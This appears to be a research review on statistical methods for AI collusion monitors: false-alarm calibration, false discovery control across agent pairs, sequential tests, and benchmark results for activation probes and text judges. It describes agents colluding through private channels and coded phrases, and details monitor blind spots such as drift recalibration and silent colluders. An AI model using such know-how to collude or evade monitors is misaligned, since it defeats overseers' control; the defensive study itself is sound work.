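Deleting every suspicious image from the calibration data pushes the false-alarm rate above the promised level, because it also removes the clean images that are hardest to tell from outliers. Checking the 50 highest-scoring images and deleting only the confirmed outliers recovers most of the lost recall with little downside. Checking 50 random images instead and calibrating on the clean ones doesn't work, because 50 images are too few to set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate.

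Contamination of the calibration sample does the most harm when the promised false-alarm rate is close to or below the base rate. If 1 in 10,000 episodes is collusive, contamination hardly affects a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate. But suppose the operator wants a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and calibrates on 300,000 unchecked episodes, about 30 of them collusive. The threshold is the highest score in the sample, so it is at least as high as the score of every colluding episode there. The chance that a new colluding episode scores higher than all 30 is at most 1 in 31, so recall is about 3% at best, however good the monitor is. An operator that wants most of its alarms to be true needs a false-alarm rate about as low as the base rate, so it has to check the top-scoring calibration episodes for collusion.

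Even in a laboratory, some "honest" episodes may be collusive. Mohsin and Rahman's honest set includes 300 runs in which they told agents to refuse an instruction to collude. An automatic check flagged 23.8% of those runs because the agents seemed to side with the colluders' goal. The flagged runs, about 71 in all, make up 3.7% of the 1,900 honest episodes, although they regard it as an upper limit.

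Checking the top-scoring episodes works only if reviewers can recognise collusion. If they miss a private code in an episode that the monitor correctly scored high, the episode stays in the honest sample and raises the threshold, which makes the next pair of agents using that code harder to flag.

### Recalibrating on recent traffic

Because prompts, tasks and models keep changing, an operator will want to recalibrate regularly. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a test for when this is due. For each new episode, the operator computes p, the share of calibration episodes that score at least as high, counting the new episode as one of them. If nothing has changed, p is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p after each episode. A p of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and a p of 0.81 cuts it to 56%. While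 nothing changes, this is a fair bet, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If it does reach 100, the traffic has very probably changed. (The limit strictly requires each p to be valid given all the earlier ones, which reusing one fixed calibration sample doesn't ensure.)

The test doesn't show why the scores have risen. In Hennhöfer and colleagues' demonstration, the cause was a steadily growing share of anomalies. In a collusion monitor, scores could rise because honest agents have a new task or because collusion is spreading. If collusion is spreading and the operator recalibrates, the monitor will start treating collusion as normal.

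Suppose an operator monitors 100,000 episodes a day and collusion slowly becomes more common among them. The table compares keeping the original threshold, which has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, with resetting it every week so that 1% of the previous week's episodes exceed it.

| Share of episodes that are collusive | Alarms a day, original threshold | Alarms a day, weekly reset | Highest possible recall, weekly reset |
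|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 1,009 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 1,890 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 5% | 5,450 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 20% | 18,800 | 1,000 | 5% |

With the original threshold, the number of alarms would rise more than fivefold by the time 5% of episodes were collusive. Resetting the threshold weekly would keep the number of alarms constant, but the monitor would miss at least four out of five collusive episodes. Collusion could grow quite fast in practice, as it did on the message board on OpenAI's internal server.

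Before retiring the old threshold, the operator can run it alongside the new one and find out why the old one now raises more alarms. Reviewers should also check the highest-scoring episodes before adding them to the calibration sample, as in Bashari and colleagues' method. Keeping an older set of carefully checked episodes for comparison helps, though it will look less and less like current traffic. The operator could instead stage new honest episodes after every update, using agents that can't communicate and have nothing to gain from colluding. But a threshold calibrated on those episodes may not keep the promised false-alarm rate for honest agents that share a channel, which are the ones a collusion monitor is most likely to flag by mistake.

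## How can false discoveries be controlled across many agents, pairs and rounds?

Calibration limits the false alarms from a single test. But a monitor looking for colluders in a large group may run thousands of tests, one for every pair of agents in every round, and each test could raise a false alarm.

If each of n independent tests has a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao calculates that with a 5% rate, this chance is 40% over 10 opportunities and 64% over 20. If the tests aren't independent, the chance can be as low as p, when false alarms always occur together, or as high as n × p, when no two ever do.

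A hundred agents form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and the numbers grow much faster for larger groups:

| Size of group | Possible groups among 100 agents | False alarms a round at a 0.1% rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4,950 | 5 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 162 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 3,921 |

If the tests on the 4,950 pairs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round is 99.3%.

### Two error rates

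The familywise error rate is the chance of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to limit it, and divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. To keep the familywise rate at 10% over 4,950 pairs, the monitor may flag a pair only if the probability of an honest pair scoring that high is at most 0.1 / 4,950, or about 0.00002.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, counted as zero when there are no alarms. Limiting this rate allows a few false alarms if there are enough true ones. An operator that suspends both agents as soon as the monitor flags them may prefer the familywise limit. If an alarm only leads to a review, one false alarm in ten is usually acceptable.

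The standard method for limiting the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It needs a p-value for every pair, meaning the probability that an honest pair would score at least as high. For m tests and a target rate α, the steps are:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k a cutoff of k × α / m.
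3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its cutoff.
4. Flag the pair at that rank and every pair ranked before it.

For 4,950 pairs and a target of 10%, the cutoffs rise in steps of 0.00002. Here are the six smallest p-values from an invented round:

| Rank | p-value | Cutoff | At or below its cutoff? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.000008 | 0.000020 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.000035 | 0.000040 | Yes |
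| 3 | 0.000070 | 0.000061 | No |
| 4 | 0.000075 | 0.000081 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.000300 | 0.000101 | No |
| 6 | 0.000450 | 0.000121 | No |

If no later pair meets its cutoff either, the procedure flags four pairs. It flags the pair at rank 3, even though that pair misses its own cutoff, because the pair at rank 4 passes. Bonferroni would flag only the pair at rank 1. A fixed threshold of 0.1% would flag all six, but the p-values at ranks 5 and 6 are about what you would expect from the most suspicious of several thousand honest pairs.

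*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a short proof that the false discovery rate is α times the share of tested pairs that are honest, provided that the p-values for honest pairs are independent and uniform. With α at 10% and four colluding pairs among 4,950, the rate is 10% × 4,946 / 4,950, or almost exactly 10%.

### How many honest scores the procedure needs

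If only one pair colludes, its p-value normally has to be below 0.00002. A conformal p-value comes from ranking a new score among n scores known to be honest, so it can't be smaller than 1 / (n + 1). The monitor therefore needs about 49,500 honest scores before it can flag a lone colluding pair, even if the collusion is blatant.

Fewer honest scores are needed when more pairs collude. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, find that the honest sample should be about m / (α × k), where k is the number of colluding pairs that stand out clearly enough to detect. With ten such pairs, 4,950 honest scores would be enough. They also prove that if the honest sample is much smaller than the number of tests, no method can both control the false discovery rate and match the recall that exact p-values would allow.

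An honest run with 100 agents supplies 4,950 pair scores, so ten runs supply the roughly 49,500 scores needed. These scores are far from independent, because the pairs in a run share agents, a task and often a model. Taking one pair from each run avoids this problem but requires about 49,500 honest runs.

An operator that can accept the familywise limit needs far fewer honest runs. It can record the highest pair score in each of nine honest runs and flag any pair in a new run whose score exceeds all nine. If the new run is honest and comparable to the others, it has a 1 in 10 chance of containing the highest of the ten scores, so the familywise rate is 10%. This holds however the pairs within a run depend on one another, because the operator compares whole runs. The drawback is that the threshold stays equally strict when several pairs collude, whereas the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoffs become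 more lenient.

Testing every pair lowers recall because it requires a stricter cutoff. If honest pairs' scores follow a normal curve and a colluding pair scores four standard deviations higher on average, a cutoff that flags 0.1% of honest pairs catches the colluding pair 82% of the time. A cutoff that flags 0.002% catches it 46% of the time.

The operator can loosen the first Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff by testing fewer pairs. If only 300 of the 4,950 pairs can exchange messages or see each other's actions, the cutoff is 0.00033 and about 3,000 honest scores are enough. The operator has to choose these pairs before looking at their scores, and will miss agents that communicate in a way it didn't think of.

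### A 10% false discovery rate can mean 90% false alarms

When nobody colludes, every alarm is false, so the share of false alarms is 100% if the monitor flags anything and zero if it doesn't. As Wang points out, the false discovery rate then equals the chance of raising any alarm. A Benjamini–Hochberg procedure set to 10% therefore raises at least one false alarm on about one in ten days without collusion.

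Suppose an operator tests the 4,950 pairs of one market each day, and agents collude on 1 day in 100. In 1,000 days there are 990 days without collusion, and about 99 of them produce a false alarm. Even if the monitor catches the colluders on all 10 remaining days and never flags an honest pair alongside them, 99 of the 109 days that someone has to investigate, or about 91%, are false alarms. The procedure's guarantee still holds, because the share of alarms that are false, averaged over all 1,000 days, is 99 / 1,000, or 9.9%.

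The base rate matters here too, because the whole day behaves like a single episode with a false-alarm rate of 10%. For half of the days with alarms to contain collusion, the operator has to lower the target to about 1%, which is roughly the probability that a day contains collusion. To be flagged, a lone colluding pair then needs a p-value below 0.000002, which requires about 495,000 honest scores. I think the easiest mistake to make with false discovery control is to read "at most 10% of alarms are false" as a guarantee about precision. That reading is close to correct only if nearly every batch of tests contains some collusion.

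The definition that Perets and Mannor (2026) give in *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* makes the difference explicit:

false discovery rate = (expected share of false alarms when there is an alarm) × (chance of an alarm)

In the example, that is 91% × 10.9% = 9.9%. The statistician John Storey proposed using the first factor alone and called it the "positive false discovery rate". If the tests are independent and each has the same chance of involving collusion, this rate equals 1 minus precision, so an operator that wants to limit wasted reviews should look at it. The operator can't keep this rate at 10% when there is no collusion at all, because any alarm is then false.

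Storey also proposed estimating the share of honest pairs from the data. Honest pairs' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of colluding pairs are mostly near 0, so the share can be estimated from the number of p-values above one half. The operator then runs Benjamini–Hochberg at α divided by that share. Bates and colleagues prove that this still controls the false discovery rate at α with conformal p-values, under the same conditions as the ordinary procedure. The adjustment is useful when a large share of cases are anomalous, but it hardly helps when collusion is rare. With four colluding pairs out of 4,950, dividing by the true share would raise the target only from 10% to 10.008%. The estimated share would also have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, far more than the 0.08% of pairs that collude.

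Bradley Efron's version, the local false discovery rate, applies to one score instead of a whole set of alarms. It is the probability that a pair with exactly this score is honest:

local false discovery rate = (1 − b) × h(s) / ((1 − b) × h(s) + b × c(s))

Here b is the base rate for pairs, and h(s) and c(s) are how often honest and colluding pairs get the score s. The formula is Bayes' theorem with the likelihood ratio c(s) / h(s), which is also used in the slope rule for choosing a threshold. If one pair colludes on 1 day in 100, the base rate is 1 in 495,000 pairs, so a score has to be about 495,000 times as likely from a colluding pair as from an honest one before collusion is as likely as not. With the earlier normal curves, that score is 5.3 standard deviations above the honest average, and a colluding pair reaches it 10% of the time.

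### The share of false alarms in one batch

The false discovery rate is also only an average over many batches. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) presents a method for bounding the share of false alarms in the batch an operator actually has. The method simulates how conformal p-values from honest cases vary together, then derives an upper limit on that share for every possible threshold. All of these limits hold at once with a chosen confidence, such as 90%.

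An operator may therefore look at the results before choosing the threshold. With ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg, the guarantee no longer holds if the operator switches from a 5% target to 10% because the first flagged too few pairs.

On a quiet day, any flag is a false alarm, so the true share of false alarms is 100% at any threshold that flags something. Song and colleagues' limit on that share must then also be 100%, except on at most one quiet day in ten. On most of the days when Benjamini–Hochberg produces a false alarm, the limit would therefore warn the operator that something is wrong, which Benjamini–Hochberg alone does not do. Song and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on a search for drugs that bind to particular proteins. The method assumes that the calibration cases and the honest test cases are interchangeable, which may not hold for pairs that share agents.

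### Pairs that share an agent

In a group of 100 agents, each agent belongs to 99 pairs. If an honest agent behaves oddly for one round, perhaps because it received an unusual task, all 99 of its pairs may score high in that round. A 0.1% false-alarm rate per pair averages about five false alarms per round, but that could mean about five unrelated alarms every round, or 99 alarms in one round out of twenty and none in the others.

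Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate if the p-values are positively dependent, which roughly means that a low p-value for one honest pair never makes high p-values for the other pairs more likely. Conformal p-values depend on one another even when the cases are unrelated, because they all use the same calibration sample. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence meets the condition. Their proof requires the honest test cases to be independent of each other and of the calibration data, so it can cover 100,000 separate episodes but not 4,950 overlapping pairs in one run.

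Overlapping pairs may be positively dependent, as in the example of the odd agent. Scoring each pair relative to the rest of its group is more worrying, because a high score for one pair lowers the others' scores.

Even the otherwise harmless dependence can invalidate some methods. Fisher's combination test merges many p-values into a single test of whether any case is anomalous. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many test cases as calibration cases, its false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

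Their guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg is also an average over calibration samples. They offer adjusted p-values for an operator that wants 90% confidence in the one sample it has, but the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from about 1/n to 4.6/n. To flag a lone colluding pair among 4,950, the operator would then need about 228,000 honest scores.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction works however the tests depend on one another. It divides the target rate by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 9.1 for 4,950 tests. The 10% target becomes 1.1%, and the cutoff for the smallest p-value falls to 0.0000022. A conformal p-value can only get that low with about 450,000 honest scores.

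E-values offer another way to handle dependence. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 when the pair is honest, like the payout from a one-dollar bet with no expected profit unless the pair is colluding. In the running example, two sellers may be using "busy morning here" to mean that they will raise the price tomorrow. Suppose that for honest sellers, a price rise follows that phrase at most 20% of the time, whatever happened before. Each time the phrase appears, the monitor bets its whole stake on a rise. The stake triples if the price goes up and halves if it doesn't. For honest sellers, each bet multiplies the stake by at most 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 on average, so the stake is a valid e-value at any time.

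Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapt Benjamini–Hochberg to e-values in a procedure called e-BH. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest rank k whose e-value is at least m / (k × α), and flags every pair up to that rank. They prove that this controls the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on one another. With m = 4,950 pairs and α = 10%, flagging a single pair requires an e-value of at least 49,500. The sellers reach this after ten price rises in a row, because 3¹⁰ is 59,049.

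A monitor that doesn't know which phrase to bet on can spread its bet over many, because, as Wang and Ramdas note, the average of several e-values is always a valid e-value. If the monitor splits its dollar among 1,000 candidate phrases and only one of them pays off, it needs 17 rises in a row instead of ten. That is a modest increase for searching a thousand codes, but it doesn't help if the real code isn't on the list.

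The next table compares the rules when one pair colludes. As before, honest pairs' scores follow a normal distribution, and the colluding pair's score is four standard deviations higher on average. The e-value is the likelihood ratio of the score, which assumes that the operator knows both distributions.

| Rule | Score needed, in standard deviations | Recall | False pairs a round at that score |
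|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed 0.1% rate | 3.1 | 82% | 5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 4.1 | 46% | 0.1 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 10% | 4.6 | 28% | 0.01 |
| e-BH, 10% | 4.7 | 24% | 0.006 |

Protecting against every kind of dependence therefore lowers recall by 18 to 22 percentage points here. Wang and Ramdas say that p-values often detect more than e-values when their assumptions hold. E-values make more sense when evidence builds up over many rounds or when nobody can calculate a trustworthy p-value.

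Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, build e-values that suit operators with few honest examples. Unlike split-conformal calibration, their method uses every honest example for both training and calibration, and it can choose between several detectors without losing its guarantee on false discoveries. They used it to find malicious prompts among ordinary ones. In the method's basic form, an e-value from n honest examples can't exceed n + 1, so flagging a lone colluding pair among 4,950 would still take about 49,500 honest examples. Their proofs also assume that the test cases are independent.

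### Monitoring that never ends

Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values in a batch before it can flag anything. A monitor that has to decide about each episode as it arrives can instead use an online method, which Perets and Mannor describe as spreading an error budget over a stream of tests.

In the original version, alpha-investing, the operator starts with a small budget, uses part of it on each test, and regains some with each alarm. LORD, a later method, sets each test's false-alarm rate by a fixed schedule based on when earlier alarms occurred. SAFFRON uses no budget on tests with fairly small p-values, so it saves budget when many cases are real. It has no advantage when nearly all tests involve honest agents, because it sets stricter false-alarm rates to make up for the tests that use no budget.

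These methods become very strict during long quiet periods. Until the next alarm, the false-alarm rates of all the tests can total at most the starting budget. If that budget is 5% and 100,000 episodes pass in a day without an alarm, the average rate is at most 1 in 2 million, whereas the monitor in the worked example needs a rate of 1 in 100,000 for 90% precision. After ten quiet days, the average is at most 1 in 20 million, and the monitor could miss quite obvious collusion. Hennhöfer and colleagues add that online methods are generally more conservative than the batch procedure because they can't use later p-values.

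The operator could reset the error budget every day, but would then risk a false alarm on each day without collusion, as with a daily Benjamini–Hochberg test. When collusion is rare, it seems more sensible to accept a fixed number of false alarms a month and set the threshold to match.

An operator that monitors the same agents over many rounds can also add up weak evidence. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total for each pair. In every round it adds the pair's score minus an allowance, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a limit. With scores in standard deviations, an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, an honest pair triggers a false alarm about once in 940 rounds. A colluding pair whose scores average one standard deviation higher takes about 10 rounds to catch, compared with about 52 for a threshold on single rounds with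 the same false alarm rate.

With 4,950 pairs, one false alarm per pair every 940 rounds means about five false alarms a round. Raising the limit from 5 to 9 cuts this to one false alarm across all pairs every ten rounds or so, but the colluding pair then takes 18 rounds to catch. These figures assume normal scores that are independent from round to round. The delay is acceptable in a market that runs for a year, but too long for a committee that votes after four rounds.

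CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but any honest pair will eventually trigger one. An anytime-valid test, such as the bet on the sellers' code, limits the chance that an honest pair ever triggers one. By Ville's inequality, which Hennhöfer and colleagues' test for changing traffic also uses, an honest pair's stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, no matter how long the monitor runs or how often the operator checks it.

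Anytime-valid tests have a weakness, because a long honest history counts against later evidence. If two sellers use the phrase innocently 20 times and a price rise follows four of those times, the stake falls to about 0.001. If they then start to collude, the monitor needs 16 rises in a row instead of ten to reach 49,500. CUSUM doesn't have this problem because its total never falls below zero. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software includes a compromise that spreads the stake over many possible starting times, which makes the test more sensitive to late changes while keeping the limit on false alarms.

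### Tests on AI agents so far

Nobody seems to have tested Benjamini–Hochberg, e-BH or an online method on covert collusion between AI agents. The closest studies test for collusion but don't control false discoveries across many pairs.

*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed the agents' posts on the German-language wiki. Its main test took pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours, counted those with two different authors, and compared this with the count after shuffling the authors' names. The p-value of 0.0005 at first looked like strong evidence of coordination, but any data would have given the same result because the program had kept only pairs of edits by different agents. All 2,286,667 pairs therefore counted as coordination, and no shuffle could have produced more.

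After the correction, the two edits came from different agents in 88.6% of the 27,162 pairs. This was a significantly lower share than in the shuffled data, because agents often edited the same page several times in a row. The agents had still coordinated quite openly, and about 32% of the edits contained wording typical of their messages to one another, such as "relay" or "cohort". The corrected test was valid, but it measured a pattern that these agents' coordination didn't produce.

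Shared pages caused dependence, as shared agents did. Adding eight busy pages, including the wiki's front page, increased the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. Murtuza left these pages out of the test and acknowledges that shuffling names only partly accounts for the remaining dependence.

Murtuza used 2,000 shuffles, so no p-value could be lower than about 0.0005. That minimum is low enough for one test of the whole wiki, but about 25 times too high to flag a lone pair among 4,950. An operator testing pairs this way would need about 49,500 shuffles per pair. Perets and Mannor's method is meant to reduce this kind of computation by sharing information between related tests, which might suit pairs with an agent in common.

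Sequential tests have come closer to being used. Mohsin and Rahman cite Tailor (2025), which combines text-based tests over repeated runs of the same groups into a sequential test. Their own monitor can use CUSUM to combine an agent's scores over four rounds, but the live alarm they report results for uses only the latest round's score.

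## How well do current collusion monitors work when false alarms must be rare?

In the most demanding test so far, the strongest monitor caught 86% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. More than 99% of its alarms would still be false at the worked example's base rate of 1 in 10,000. The monitor also reacts mainly to the instruction to collude, whether or not the agents follow that instruction.

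### NARCBench

In April 2026, Rose and colleagues released NARCBench, a benchmark for monitors that read agents' activations. Its main part has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes between two options. Each scenario has an honest version and a collusive one, in which two members first agree in a private channel to push the worse option. A probe trained on the colluders' and honest members' activations gives every agent a score. The monitor then has to turn the four agents' data into a single value, and the benchmark compares five ways of doing so:

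- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- Asymmetry Probe gives a small classifier the mean, variance and range of the scores, plus the Deception Split.
- Sorted Concatenation puts the agents in order of their scores and trains a classifier on their combined activations.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

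Suppose two colluders score 2.6 and 2.2 and the two honest agents score 0.4 and 0. Peak Suspicion gives 2.6 and Deception Split gives 2.2. If nobody colludes but one odd agent scores 2.6 and the others score 0.3, 0.1 and 0, Peak Suspicion still gives 2.6, while Deception Split falls to 1.4. One odd agent is therefore less likely to cause a false alarm with Deception Split, but Deception Split assumes that exactly two agents collude.

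Two other parts of the benchmark test whether the monitors work on tasks they weren't trained on. One has six new kinds of tasks, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a stock price. In the other, one blackjack player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through table talk. For each model, the table gives the AUROC of the best of the five methods.

| Model | Committee | New kinds of task | Blackjack signals |
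|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Honest runs per model, at most | 50 | 36 | 20 |

These numbers somewhat overstate the performance an operator could expect, because the best method differs from column to column and the operator has to pick one in advance. Activation Alignment was the best method for GPT-OSS-20B on both new parts, but it did no better than chance for Qwen3-32B on the new kinds of task. Rose and colleagues also kept only collusive runs in which both colluders coordinated and carried out the plan, so the AUROCs leave out failed attempts.

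At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of the collusion in the new kinds of task. Mohsin and Rahman reran the published code with all six kinds pooled, and the best method for each model caught 17% to 23%. In the blackjack games, Activation Alignment caught every colluding pair without a false alarm, but with only 20 honest runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. That limit falls to 8% with 36 honest runs and 6% with 50, so no part of NARCBench can show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is as low as 1%.

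Larger groups can also make detection harder. With two colluders among eight agents instead of four, Peak Suspicion's AUROC on the new kinds of task fell from 0.84 to 0.51 for Qwen3-32B, although it stayed at 1.00 for blackjack.

*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) reports similar AUROCs for simulated auctions in which some bidders collude through text or through a fixed code in their internal states. They averaged 0.993 when all bidders ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. Neither average is enough to calculate recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

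### Audits that don't read activations

Colosseum, the framework by Nakamura and colleagues, measures collusion by how much a group of agents gains from it. The agents share a task, such as dividing software tickets among themselves. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have earned, given what everyone else did, minus the reward it earned. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. If two suspected colluders each have a regret of 1 point and the other agents each have a regret of 4, the advantage is 3.

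In one study, researchers gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to collude, and compared the results with runs in which all messages were public. The coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence, because 11 or more models would show a rise 32% of the time if the channel had no effect. When the researchers also told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, which would happen by chance 1% of the time.

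A language model read the messages and rated collusion from 0 to 5, but its ratings often did not match the coalition advantage. The rating rose by at least one point for only 2 of the 19 models when they had the channel without the instruction, and for 15 when they had the instruction. Models with a larger coalition advantage did not tend to get higher ratings, so auditors would reach different conclusions depending on which measure they used.

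Colosseum is designed to compare models and situations. Its audits assume that the auditor knows which agents form the coalition, information that a monitor usually lacks. To turn the coalition advantage into an alarm, an operator could calculate it for every pair of agents and set the threshold from the highest value in each honest run. A group of six has 15 pairs, and one of them will often do better than the rest by luck.

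Tailor's sequential test, published as *Audit the Whisper* (2025), also works without activations. It can add up weak signs of a private code over repeated runs, so it suits groups that stay together, such as sellers who trade in the same market every day. Mohsin and Rahman point out that *Audit the Whisper* doesn't include agents who are told to collude and refuse. An audit of this kind would need about 3,000 honest runs without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its false alarm rate is below 0.1%.

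### A benchmark with agents who refuse

In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman published a harder test based on NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios. Groups of three to eight agents, all running the open model Qwen3-14B, discuss a case for four rounds and then vote. The number of colluders ranges from one to all but one. The colluders receive a private brief with a motive and an instruction to steer the committee unnoticed. If there are at least two, they also get a private channel.

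What makes the test hard is the variety of honest episodes:

| Kind of episode | Number | What sets it apart |
|---|---:|---|
| Collusion | 1,000 | Some agents have the brief |
| Ordinary | 700 | No agent has special instructions |
| Honest coordination | 600 | Some agents compare notes in private to check the evidence properly |
| Refusal | 300 | Some agents have the colluders' brief and a note that they have decided not to go along with it |
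| Open preference | 150 | Some agents favour the colluders' option and may say so |
| Cost pressure | 150 | The chair tells everyone that costs favour that option |

The 1,900 episodes without collusion are enough to measure recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, which allows 19 false alarms. A larger set of 3,894 episodes allows four false alarms at a 0.1% rate.

The monitors have to score each episode before the vote, because collusion counts as successful when every colluder votes for the chosen option, and the votes would therefore reveal the result. A rule that flags any episode with a vote for that option has an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it can't be used before the vote. For two language models that judged the public conversation, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they no longer saw the votes. NARCBench's committee part scores episodes after the vote, which may explain some of its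 perfect AUROCs.

Scoring monitors only on successful collusion would also make the task easier. The colluders succeeded in 412 of the 1,000 attempts, and the table counts all 1,000.

| Monitor, before the vote | Recall at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rule that looks for votes | 0% | – |
| NARCBench probe | 7% | 0.76 |
| Same type of probe, retrained on this benchmark | 6% | 0.78 |
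| Word-count classifier | 20% | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 18% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 10% | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | 25% | 0.67 |
| Probe also trained on look-alike honest episodes | 86% | 0.99 |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 45% | 0.91 |

The retrained NARCBench probe has a better AUROC than the Mistral judge, but catches only a quarter as many attempts.

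The 86% comes from a probe that had honest coordinators and refusers among its negative examples. Its recall was similar, at 87%, on a second task in which a board reviews proposed code changes and colluders try to get a flawed one approved.

### What the probes respond to

In NARCBench, colluders have a private instruction to collude and honest agents don't, so a probe can learn to recognise the instruction rather than the agent's decision. Mohsin and Rahman found that the retrained NARCBench probe did no better than chance at telling colluders from agents that refused to collude (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations deviate from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary agents.

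The strongest probe separates colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but only when the agents' instructions are in their context. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the brief and the private messages and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80, on the code-review task and with two other models. Part of this drop could come from showing the probe a kind of input it had never seen.

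A second comparison supports the same conclusion without changing the input. In 154 of the 1,000 collusion episodes, the agents had the brief but neither made a private deal nor voted for the chosen option. The probe still flagged 59% of these, compared with 90% of the episodes in which the agents acted on the brief. During live discussions, it usually raises the alarm in the same round that the brief arrives.

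Even simple differences can reveal which agents were instructed. A classifier that saw only the length and number of an agent's messages, its speaking position and the size of the committee distinguished colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88. It did little better than chance at distinguishing colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.54.

Such a probe can still be useful if the monitor can't see the agents' instructions, for example when an attacker has inserted one into a document. An operator who can read the instructions doesn't need the probe to learn that one of them orders collusion.

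Comparisons between probes and text monitors have a related problem, because text monitors can't detect collusion that doesn't show in the text. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. To test how well collusion could be detected from the public record, Mohsin and Rahman labelled which option each message supported and trained a classifier on every member's position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 5% of all attempts and none of those in which colluders kept quiet. The strongest probe caught 77% of the quiet attempts.

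This ceiling applies only to the positions that agents take. The Mistral judge caught 25%, so it must have picked up something else, perhaps tone or hedging. But a better reader of public positions would not close the gap. The probe is ahead largely because it can detect the private brief, which the public messages don't contain. (Silent attempts also did less damage. They made up only 19% of the successful ones.)

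### A probe trained on free choices

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations also reveal the decision to collude by giving agents the colluders' brief and telling them they could choose whether to follow it. About 1,800 joined and 560 refused. All of them had the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate the two groups can't rely on differences in their instructions.

On new scenarios, this probe separated clear joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98. In the main benchmark, it separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.93, which fell to 0.73 after the brief was gone. The activations therefore do contain information about the decision whether to collude.

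The probe is much weaker as an alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it initially caught only 19% of committee attempts. Adding honest episodes to the training raised this to 30%, and adding agents who had freely chosen whether to coordinate for an honest reason raised it to 45%. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it caught 24%. In a simpler version of the probe, increasing the number of joiners from 160 to 674 raised recall only from 10% to 14%.

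In another test, Mohsin and Rahman built the goal into the model itself by training copies of it on colluders' replies with the brief removed. These copies voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time without any instruction. At its usual 1% threshold, the strongest probe flagged all 100 runs with these agents, but it also flagged 21% of the runs with agents trained on honest replies, so the threshold was useless here. The free-choice probe caught 14% of the colluding runs and raised no false alarms in 198 honest runs, which puts its false-alarm rate below about 1.5%.

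Neither kind of training covers collusion that develops without any instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on Shi, Zhang and Yang's game, where incentives lead two agents to approve each other's work. The probe performed at chance, while a simple word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion in their chat. Rose and colleagues used the same set-up and got an AUROC of 0.73 from the best of their five methods and about 0.5 from three others. Their agents almost never mentioned collusion when they justified their verdicts, so some of them may just have judged badly.

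### Finding the colluding group

A monitor that doesn't know how many agents collude can search over all possible groups with a scan statistic. Epidemiologists use scan statistics to find clusters of disease on a map. Mohsin and Rahman apply the idea to the agents' probe scores. For a suspected group C, they calculate:

S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the rest) / √(1/size of C + 1/size of the rest)

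The denominator accounts for the greater variation in averages over few agents. The monitor treats the group with the highest S as its suspects and uses that group's S as the risk value.

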